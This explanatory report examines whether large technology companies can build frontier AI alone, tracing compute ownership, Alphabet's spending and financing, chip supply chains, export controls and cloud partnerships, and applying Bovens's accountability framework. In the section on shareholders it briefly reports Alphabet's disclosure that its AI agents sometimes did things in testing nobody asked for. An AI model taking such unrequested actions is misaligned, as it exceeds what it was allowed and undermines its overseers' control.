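# Whether Large Technology Companies Can Build Frontier AI Alone, and What It Means for Public Accountability

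## What it means to build AI alone, and what accountability requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, then need more of the same chips to run the finished models for users. The computing capacity these chips supply is called compute. A few companies, referred to here as the large technology companies, do most of this work. Some are long-established groups, namely Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Others are AI developers that have grown to comparable value, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and in places rely on them. It is an open question how far the companies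 could continue without governments or smaller firms, and who could hold them accountable for systems that affect the public.

Companies have replaced public institutions as the main owners of AI supercomputers. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a system of 200,000 chips that belonged to the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), with hardware worth about $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces the change through a dataset of about 500 systems. Companies owned a little under 40% of the dataset's computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership account for the rest. The performance of the best company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared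 with 1.9 for the best public ones, so the ratio between them grew roughly eightfold over six years.

Those percentages come from a small sample. The dataset includes a system if it uses AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, reached at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The researchers estimate that the dataset captures only 10 to 20% of the capacity that fits this definition, so one added machine can shift the shares noticeably. Coverage is also uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity in the data and none of Apple's. But governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the private share is, if anything, probably higher than 80%. Pilz and colleagues consider the direction of the change robust, and better coverage seems unlikely to reverse it.

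Epoch AI, a research group whose staff also worked on the supercomputer study, has since estimated shares of the world's AI compute by counting chips instead of supercomputers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These five are the hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale. Their share is lower than 80% because it excludes the rest of the private sector.

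Developers do not have to own the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using slightly more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, though the estimate is highly uncertain. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers, some of which build competing models. Universities and government agencies can also rent, but a large block of chips costs more than most academic groups can afford.

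### Three meanings of "alone"

A company might pay for frontier AI alone, physically build it alone, or release it without anyone's permission. People who ask whether a company "could do it alone" often mean all three at once.

Paying alone means using only the company's own earnings and savings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres is nearing $1 trillion a year and already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading that investment. A company that spends more than its profits has to borrow or sell shares. It then depends on private investors, which is different from depending on a government.

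Besides money, the company needs land, electricity, permits and chips that other firms manufacture. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if past trends continued, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and money were attainable, but power looked like the main constraint because a site of that size would run into permitting delays, equipment shortages and perhaps local opposition. Companies can partly avoid this problem by spreading one training run over several sites, but each site needs its own grid connection and permits.

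Companies have the most freedom over release. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, while firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In 2026 the US government arranged for frontier models to be scrutinized before release, but the scrutiny was voluntary and the testing process was classified. A developer can therefore choose its own release date even if it depends on other firms for nearly all its chips.

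### The parts that outsiders play

Governments and smaller firms take part in frontier AI in several ways, and each gives them something different to hold back or impose.

| Part | What the outside body does | What it can hold back or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | A government pays for research, chips or data centres | Further money |
| Customer | A public agency buys models or cloud services | The next contract |
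| Host | A state or town provides land, grid access and permits | Permission to build or operate |
| Regulator | A public authority sets binding rules and checks compliance | Fines, orders, access to a market |
| Coercer | A government uses or threatens emergency, procurement or criminal powers | Compulsion, exclusion from public work |
| Supplier | A smaller firm sells equipment, data or cloud capacity | Deliveries |
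| Rival | A smaller firm offers a competing model | Nothing directly, but it gives customers somewhere else to go |
| Evaluator | An outside organisation tests models or reviews safety practices | Its findings or its approval |

The label is a poor guide to power. Customers can usually make demands, but *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, found councils with almost no alternative suppliers. Microsoft accounted for more than £1 billion in contract value since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, and digital leads at several councils complained that AI vendors did not respond when they asked for features suited to public services. A government can also have several roles at once. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that the United States was Anthropic's customer when it threatened the company with the Defense Production Act, a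 statute for commandeering private production in wartime and emergencies.

Evaluators depend most on what others do with their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that, as in financial auditing, private auditors should examine the companies, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and public authorities should set and enforce the standards. Without public standards and enforcement, an auditor can do little. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

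### Testing for leverage

Leverage is the power to change what a company does by withholding an input it cannot quickly replace. Whether an outside body has leverage depends on whether it can withhold the input, whether the company can find a substitute, and how long that would take.

The power to withhold can be weaker than it looks, because it depends on a government's willingness to use it. American controls on the export of advanced chips have restricted who can build frontier systems. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers, produced by training, that make a model work). Chesterman recounts that the next administration kept the chip controls in adapted form. But it declined to enforce the wider rule and moved to rescind it, although the technology had not changed.

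Substitutes often exist but are expensive to adopt in practice. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, explains that a public service leaving its cloud provider has to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the identity and monitoring systems, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. Tran points out that a state can have full legal authority over a service and still have no practicable way to change the supplier without disrupting the service.

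Time matters more in AI than in most industries. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every nine months, so a developer that waits nine months for replacement chips or power could find that the leading system is now twice as powerful. A supplier that can cause such a delay can have serious leverage even when a substitute is certain to arrive. An evaluator that refuses to test a model, however, causes no delay if the company can release the model untested, so it has leverage only when a law or contract requires the test before release.

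The same test applies to companies that supply governments. In 2022 and 2023 Ukraine's armed resistance relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Chatham House describes the resulting uncertainty over who decided when and where it would work. Most countries face a milder version of this dependence with AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and nearly every other state gets its access through foreign companies, on terms those companies and their home governments can change.

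### What accountability requires

Leverage tells us who can press a company. It leaves open whether the company owes anyone an explanation. For that the standard account comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the European Union, and complained that "accountability" had become a word for good government in general. The article defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The relationship has to meet these conditions:

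- the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum;
- the forum can ask questions;
- the forum can pass judgement;
- the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates accountability from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need not be legal, and can include a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation.

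Suppose a company sells an AI model that hospital pharmacists use to check doses, and for one week the model gives wrong answers about a common drug. The company posts a long and candid explanation on its website. This is only transparency, because nobody required the explanation or can question the company about it. The company then hires an outside evaluator, who interviews the engineers and publishes a harsh review. This adds questioning and judgement, and Bovens accepts that an actor can take on the obligation voluntarily and that bad publicity is a consequence, so the arrangement may barely qualify as accountability. But it is fragile, because the company chose the evaluator and can decline to renew the contract, and the evaluator does not act for the public.

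Then a parliamentary committee summons the chief executive, asks its questions in public and condemns the company's testing. The committee cannot fine anyone, but the medicines regulator reads its findings and suspends sales of the product. All the elements are now present, though no single body holds them all. Bovens (2006), *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, a longer version of the argument, allows for this division, in which an ombudsman may gather the facts, a parliament may debate them and a minister may impose the sanction.

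In the longer version, accountability is public because the account is open to citizens and concerns matters in the public domain, such as public money or public authority. Private bodies fall within it when they receive public funding or exercise public privileges. This covers an AI company's government contracts, but public accountability for a model built with private money and sold to private customers needs a further argument. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the public may hold private firms to public standards because they now set rules of speech, visibility and opportunity that work like public rules, although no political community authorised them. A company could reply that many products affect millions of people and that ordinary product and consumer law is the proper way to deal with them. That reply has some force for a faulty dosing tool, but less for systems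 whose failures may affect people who never bought or used them.

Accountability is also limited as a concept because it requires actors to explain what they have already done. Bovens notes that actors anticipate criticism and adjust in advance, which gives the forum some influence over future decisions. But for decisions that cannot be undone, Rosenbacke and colleagues want identifiable people who can stop the decision while that still makes a difference, as well as an account afterwards. A country could therefore require a company to get permission before releasing a model without requiring it to answer for the release later, or the reverse.

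### Needing a government and answering to it

A company may depend heavily on a government without having to explain its conduct to it. Bovens separates accountability from control, which includes any means of directing what someone does, such as orders, financial incentives or export rules. A government that cuts off a company's chip supply exercises control, and it can do so without hearing the company, publishing its reasons or judging any particular conduct. Private leverage is even further from public accountability. A cloud provider that threatened to switch off a developer's servers might well change the developer's behaviour, but it would be acting for its own shareholders.

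Conversely, a regulator can bind a firm that it does not fund, host or buy from, so long as the firm wants to sell in its territory. The European Union adopted its AI Act, a general law on AI systems, in 2024 without having to finance American developers first. A regulator needs legal authority, staff who understand the systems they examine, and a penalty large enough to influence firms.

Accountability can weaken when governments depend on the companies they regulate. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments rely on these companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue. A health ministry whose hospitals run on one company's cloud can still fine that company, but ordering it to suspend the service would be much harder, because the ministry would first have to find its hospitals another supplier.

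## Google and the limits of self-supply

Google comes closer than any other company to supplying everything it needs for frontier AI. It designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centres, employs the researchers who train its Gemini models, and puts those models into products that billions of people already use. Until 2026 its advertising and cloud businesses also brought in more than enough cash to pay for all this. If Google still has to get something from others, its competitors probably do too.

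Google's parent company, Alphabet, made much the same case to investors in June 2026, describing a "full-stack approach to AI" that runs from cables and chips to Search and YouTube (Alphabet, 2026). But it gave the presentation to sell about $80 billion of new shares, because it no longer planned to pay for the next stage from its earnings alone.

### Cash

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, here mainly data centres and chips. The companies' spending forecasts to investors totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion for the whole year.

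| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion, including finance leases | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion, cash payments only | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The guidance figures add up correctly, though Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its number may not cover the same twelve months as the others. The quarterly total is less consistent. Alphabet's figure matches its published accounts, but Amazon's includes finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that Microsoft's cash payments were $39.4 billion. Fitzgerald's total requires a Microsoft figure of about $45 billion, so it probably includes Microsoft's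 finance leases too. The four rows of the table add up to $204 billion. The disagreement is small relative to the sums involved and concerns what counts as spending.

The clearest sign of strain is in Alphabet's free cash flow, which is the cash its operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives both numbers from the third-quarter accounts:

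$42,290 million − $51,355 million = −$9,065 million

A year earlier, the same calculation gave a surplus of $24.5 billion. Free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter of 2026, by $5.9 billion, and over the first nine months of the year Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion in cash against $132.0 billion of capital expenditure. The company remained profitable throughout because it deducts the cost of a server from profit gradually over its working life, which Google puts at six years, but deducts the full price from free cash flow when it pays.

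Two other items deepened the third-quarter deficit. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over Android, its phone software, and its inventory grew by $3.2 billion as it prepared to sell complete chip systems to outside customers. Without those items, Google would have overspent by only about $0.6 billion that quarter. But the guidance implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year. If operations bring in about $52 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, the shortfall will be between $11 billion and $21 billion.

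Other companies are in a similar position. Ehsan adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, more than their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. This was the first time capital expenditure had exceeded operating cash flow since the data began in 2011. Microsoft was the exception, with $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter, though it too sold $25 billion of bonds in October. But Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the full twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year before.

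### What lenders and shareholders can demand

Alphabet raised far more than it needed to fill the gap. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. It had already begun a share sale in June, worth $84.8 billion according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Not all of that money arrived in June, because Alphabet planned to sell $40 billion of the shares gradually on the open market (Alphabet, 2026). Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment group, bought another $10 billion directly.

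Buyers of the notes can demand interest and repayment on agreed dates, and can sue if Alphabet fails to pay. Alphabet's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists notes due in 2066. Bonds from a company this creditworthy rarely give lenders any say in what it builds or how it tests its products. Lenders can refuse to buy the next issue or ask for a higher rate, which would slow the company down, but they have no right to an explanation of how Google decides that a model is ready.

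Shareholders in principle have more power because they elect the board, but Alphabet's share structure takes most of that power away. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten, and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 5,822 million Class A shares and 837 million Class B shares in January 2026. Class B therefore had about 59% of the votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares. Berkshire's $10 billion bought 14 million Class A shares and 14 million Class C shares, which together carry about one vote in a thousand, based on the January share count.

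Shareholders can still sell, as they did in October, when Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% on the day after the third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). A fall of that size matters to managers, whose pay comes partly in shares, and it makes it more expensive for Alphabet to raise more money by selling shares. But the analysts whom Gerut quotes complained about slow growth in search advertising and about Alphabet's use of shareholders' money to build data centres. None of them raised the safety of Google's models. Investors will ask about safety when they think an accident would reduce their returns.

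American law requires companies that raise money in public markets to disclose material risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. These disclosures also help people who own no shares. In its third-quarter filing, Alphabet warned that its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet owes this disclosure to investors, so the rest of the public can read it but cannot demand more.

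If nobody would lend to Alphabet or buy its shares, Google could still stay at the frontier on the income from its operations, although it would have to slow down and might fall behind a competitor with better access to money. Those operations brought in about $180 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, roughly twice Alphabet's entire capital expenditure in 2025. On this view, investors have leverage only over whether Google expands very fast or extremely fast.

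However, Alphabet has already committed much of its future cash. Its purchase commitments were $811.0 billion at the end of June, and the short-term portion, $200.7 billion, was more than a year of operating cash flow. Rijo reports that the total had risen to $924.4 billion by the end of September. Some of this will pay for energy, video rights and goods that Google plans to resell, so not all of it is future capital expenditure. But a company with these contracts cannot easily go back to funding itself from earnings if it can no longer raise money in the markets. Alphabet told investors that difficulty raising money could restrict its ability to invest.

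### Chips, data centres, data, researchers and customers

The chips at the centre of this spending are Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, which carry out the large matrix multiplications used in neural networks. Google uses them to train Gemini and to answer Search queries. Few competitors have this advantage, since most developers depend on Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and pay its profit margin. Google still buys Nvidia's chips because many cloud customers have written their software for them, and Alphabet calls Nvidia's chips a core part of its range.

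Google now also sells TPUs. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) describes complete systems that combine the chips with networking and software. Supply is scarce, and managers said on the second-quarter earnings call that TPUs go first to developing frontier models, then to Google's other products and outside customers, according to the summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

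Google has more than 30 data centres and more than 40 cloud regions. In March 2026 it paid $5.9 billion for Intersect, a company that develops energy projects and data centres, to open new sites faster. It still leases buildings, and by September it had signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. It also rents computing capacity from outside providers, including SpaceX, a competitor in AI, while its own capacity catches up with demand. Its sites also need power and permits, which Google can pay for but depends on others to provide.

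Epoch AI estimated that hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It tracked chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and converted them to a common unit based on the peak speed of one Nvidia model. Because this method measures who holds the chips, the figure can make the hyperscalers seem more independent than they are. All of these designers except Huawei have their main AI chips made by the same company, so most of the 71% comes from a single manufacturer.

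Google has less control over its data than over its buildings. It has an enormous store of searches, videos, maps and email, and an index of most of the public web. But publishers and video makers hold the rights to much of what it copies, and users have legal rights over their personal data. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, also requires Google to get users' consent before combining their data across certain services, and to share search data with competing search engines. Regulators can therefore make Google's data less valuable even if Google keeps all of it.

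Google has some of the best AI researchers in the world, most of them in its laboratory Google DeepMind. Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper introducing it later left the company. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 as part of a deal with the start-up Character.AI that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion. Researchers who leave take what they know with them, and so far their departures have created competitors for Google without stopping its work.

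Finally, Google can put a new model in front of a large part of humanity without asking another company to distribute it, because thirteen of its products have more than a billion users each. The Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search and related advertising brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, and the cloud business brought in $30.7 billion.

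Users and advertisers can leave, though few leave at the same time. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI answers will replace the pages on which Google sells advertisements. If they are right, the technology Google is building would reduce the income that pays for it. Cloud customers are committing for longer. In September, Alphabet had $567.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come, although it will receive that money only if its customers can pay.

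### One chip and its makers

Google announced Ironwood, the seventh generation of its TPU, in April 2025. An eighth generation has followed, and it reaches production in much the same way. Google's engineers decide what the chip should do and how its parts fit together. Broadcom, an American chip company, then helps turn this design into a detailed layout and supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip quickly. Google has more recently brought in the Taiwanese designer MediaTek for some of this work, so it already has an alternative to Broadcom at this stage.

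The finished design goes to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. TSMC builds up the circuits on silicon discs in hundreds of steps, cuts out the chips, and mounts each processor next to its memory so that data can pass between them quickly. Only Samsung and Intel offer manufacturing at a comparable level, and neither can use the same design files, because each manufacturer has its own rules for how to draw a transistor and how closely to pack the wiring. Google and its partners would have to redo the layout, make test chips and correct the faults. That would take perhaps two years, and longer if Samsung or Intel had to build a new factory first. TSMC's first plant in Arizona, for example, began construction in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024.

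Google has no practical alternative to TSMC. Buying from Nvidia, Amazon or AMD would not help if TSMC stopped production, because TSMC makes their AI chips too.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuit patterns. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that the German firm Zeiss polishes to nearly atomic smoothness. ASML is the only company that sells such machines, as its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon gave up on the technology. It delivered its first prototypes in 2006, after years of research paid for partly with public money, and chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019.

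A chipmaker can make some advanced chips with older ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. This is slower and produces more faulty chips, and it gets harder as the features shrink. China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

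Each Ironwood chip also needs 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips linked by vertical connections. Ordinary memory is cheaper but cannot feed data to the processor fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Switching suppliers can be slow, even between experienced makers. Samsung, for example, spent about a year and a half trying to get one version of its HBM through Nvidia's tests.

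| Step | Who does it | Who else could | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed chip layout | Broadcom, MediaTek | Several design firms, or more of Google's own engineers | One chip generation, about two years |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Samsung, Intel | About two years for a new design, three or more if a new factory is necessary |
| EUV machines | ASML | Nobody at present | Ten years or more for a newcomer |
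| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The same three, if they have spare capacity | One to two years to approve a supplier, longer to build a plant |

These estimates are based on how long similar changes have taken. A company as rich as Google might move faster, but money has not done much to speed up the slowest parts, such as learning to manufacture a new chip without too many faults.

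How quickly a cut-off would affect Google also depends on the supplier. If TSMC stopped delivering, Google would have no new TPUs within months, though the chips in its data centres would keep running for years. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could go on producing with the ones it had, and Google might notice only when TSMC failed to expand. If ASML refused to service existing machines, the damage would come much sooner. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, so a company that went two years without new chips would fall roughly six times behind. Falling behind matters most if Google alone loses its supply. If TSMC's factories stopped for everyone, for instance in a blockade of Taiwan, nearly all of Google's competitors would be in trouble too, and Google's existing stock of chips might even become an advantage.

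The suppliers have little reason to do any of this. TSMC earns a great deal from AI chips and would frighten its other customers if it cut one off to influence that customer's behaviour. In normal times, suppliers use their strong position to raise prices and decide who gets scarce capacity.

### How export controls turn suppliers into a lever

Governments can block sales that a supplier wants to make. The United States does this through licensing rules that apply well beyond its borders. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence if the factory uses American technology or software, as every advanced factory does.

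The Chinese company Huawei was in something like Google's position. It designed advanced phone chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and TSMC made them. In May 2020 Washington extended its rule to cover these chips, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Although Huawei had money, skilled designers and strong government support, it took almost three years to release a new phone with an advanced processor, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with older equipment. By then TSMC was two generations ahead. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although part of that drop came from its sale of a phone brand. The case suggests that chip design alone gives little protection and that a replacement arrives late and is somewhat worse, though one case cannot settle how Google would fare.

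Washington widened the approach in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018. Under American pressure, the government let the licence lapse in 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine. From 2023 it also required licences for some of ASML's older models. The United States had influence over these decisions partly because ASML's light-source business is in San Diego.

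These powers are more theoretical against Google. Export controls have mainly helped American developers by holding back their Chinese competitors. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each pass or apply rules that stopped a key supplier from serving Google, but none has tried this against an American AI company. Google could not quickly replace these suppliers, but all three countries rely on the United States for their security and would probably not dare to cut Google off. The United States government could do more, and the growth of TPU sales gives it another way to exert pressure. A company that sells AI chips abroad, or installs them in foreign data centres, may need export licences that a company serving cloud customers from the United States does not.

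The government can also use this lever without judging how a company behaves. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In August the administration agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December the president announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200, for a 25% share. Nvidia had not explained itself to any public forum in between. The government had changed its mind about China and about the price, so it controlled Nvidia's sales without holding the company to account.

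### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

OpenAI had no older businesses like Google's to pay for its chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments came to $175 billion a year, close to everything Alphabet's operations brought in over the twelve months to September 2026.

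On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and possibly the government for financing. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. Lenders worry about accepting AI chips as security for a loan because the chips lose value quickly, at a rate nobody knows. If the government promised to repay the debt should OpenAI fail, the risk would move from lenders to taxpayers, and lenders would charge less interest and lend a larger part of the cost.

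Friar corrected the remark that evening in a LinkedIn post, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure. The word "backstop", Friar wrote, had "muddied the point", which was that government should play its part in building American industrial capacity. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions.

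The correction was narrower than it sounded. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US factories whose chips OpenAI might later buy. In an October letter, the company had also asked the White House for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centres, and for loans or guarantees for makers of power equipment and other industrial supplies. OpenAI can reasonably say that help for a whole industry differs from a guarantee of its own debts. But a tax credit for data centres would have lowered its costs directly, at public expense.

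In February 2026 OpenAI reported $110 billion of new private investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Sacks's argument is convincing about the technology, since several companies can build frontier models, but less convincing about the debts. A company with commitments of this size owes money or future business to chipmakers, cloud providers and builders. If they all faced losses together, a government that had refused to guarantee anything in advance might still step in.

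Google has become a guarantor itself. At the end of June 2026, it had provided backstops worth up to $51.4 billion for data centres that other companies were building. By the end of September, its backstops and guarantees for data centres and power equipment came to $98.5 billion. Much as Friar described, Google promises to pay if a tenant cannot, which makes it easier for the builder to borrow. In return, Alphabet can take over the lease after a default and use the building or rent it to someone else. A government that guaranteed an AI company's debts could ask for similar rights, and it could also require safety tests or access for inspectors as a condition of the loan. When OpenAI dropped the idea of a guarantee for its own data centres, taxpayers avoided a formal risk, and the company avoided having a creditor with public duties.

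## OpenAI, Anthropic and the part played by smaller firms

OpenAI and Anthropic both began small. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations, and seven of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google had more money, chips and researchers than either. By 2021 it also had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, four months later.

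Some of the large companies did not expect to catch up quickly by themselves. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, draws on internal documents collected from them. One cloud company described its partnership with a developer as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. The report also quotes a cloud company that feared it would miss the chance to develop the technology around its own models if it waited for them to mature.

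These documents suggest that a partnership was faster than building alone, but they don't show that building alone was impossible. Google would probably have released a good chatbot eventually without OpenAI, though later and more cautiously. The small firms also needed the large ones. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. OpenAI would probably not have had the compute to train its later models without Microsoft or another large cloud provider.

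### What the clouds paid for

The FTC began its study in January 2024 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions even when it suspects no offence. It sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet and collected their answers until September. By then the three cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had promised to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services.

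FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which an AI developer spends part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. Amazon, for example, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the time of the report. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, excluding any commitments made after the second half of that investment. Some of Amazon's money therefore came back to it as cloud revenue, while Amazon kept its stake. The risk was also smaller than the headline sums. One cloud company calculated that if its partner ran out of money, it could recover the cost of building the computing capacity by reselling it or using it internally.

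The developers got discounted compute, technical help and a sales channel to the clouds' business customers. In return the investors received rights that varied from one partnership to another:

- Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic.
- At least one investor could advise its partner's leadership and received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.
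- At least one developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.
- Investors could see confidential customer numbers and finances, and several had access to the technology itself. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

Access to OpenAI's technology mattered most to Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, compute and data to do so.

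The study met some of Bovens's conditions for accountability. The companies had to answer a public body, which could ask for documents that no competitor or customer could have obtained. But staff published the results in aggregated form, redacted many passages, and said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in its press release that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Andrew Ferguson, who replaced Khan as chair three days after the vote to publish, had partly dissented. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) described the study as quick and narrow. Seven months later, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm publication, still called the study's significance uncertain.

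### The terms in 2026

The sums in the FTC report now look small.

| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Later position | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Stake of about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025 | An additional $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | $18 billion invested by June 2026; projected stake of 14.7% | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
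| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | Projected stake of 13.7% | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft but also extended them. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. It kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology and sell its models, and those rights end between 2030 and 2032, according to a summary of *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. OpenAI has since spread its business to other companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts its contract with Oracle at about $300 billion, and Epoch AI notes that Amazon's cloud now offers OpenAI's models too.

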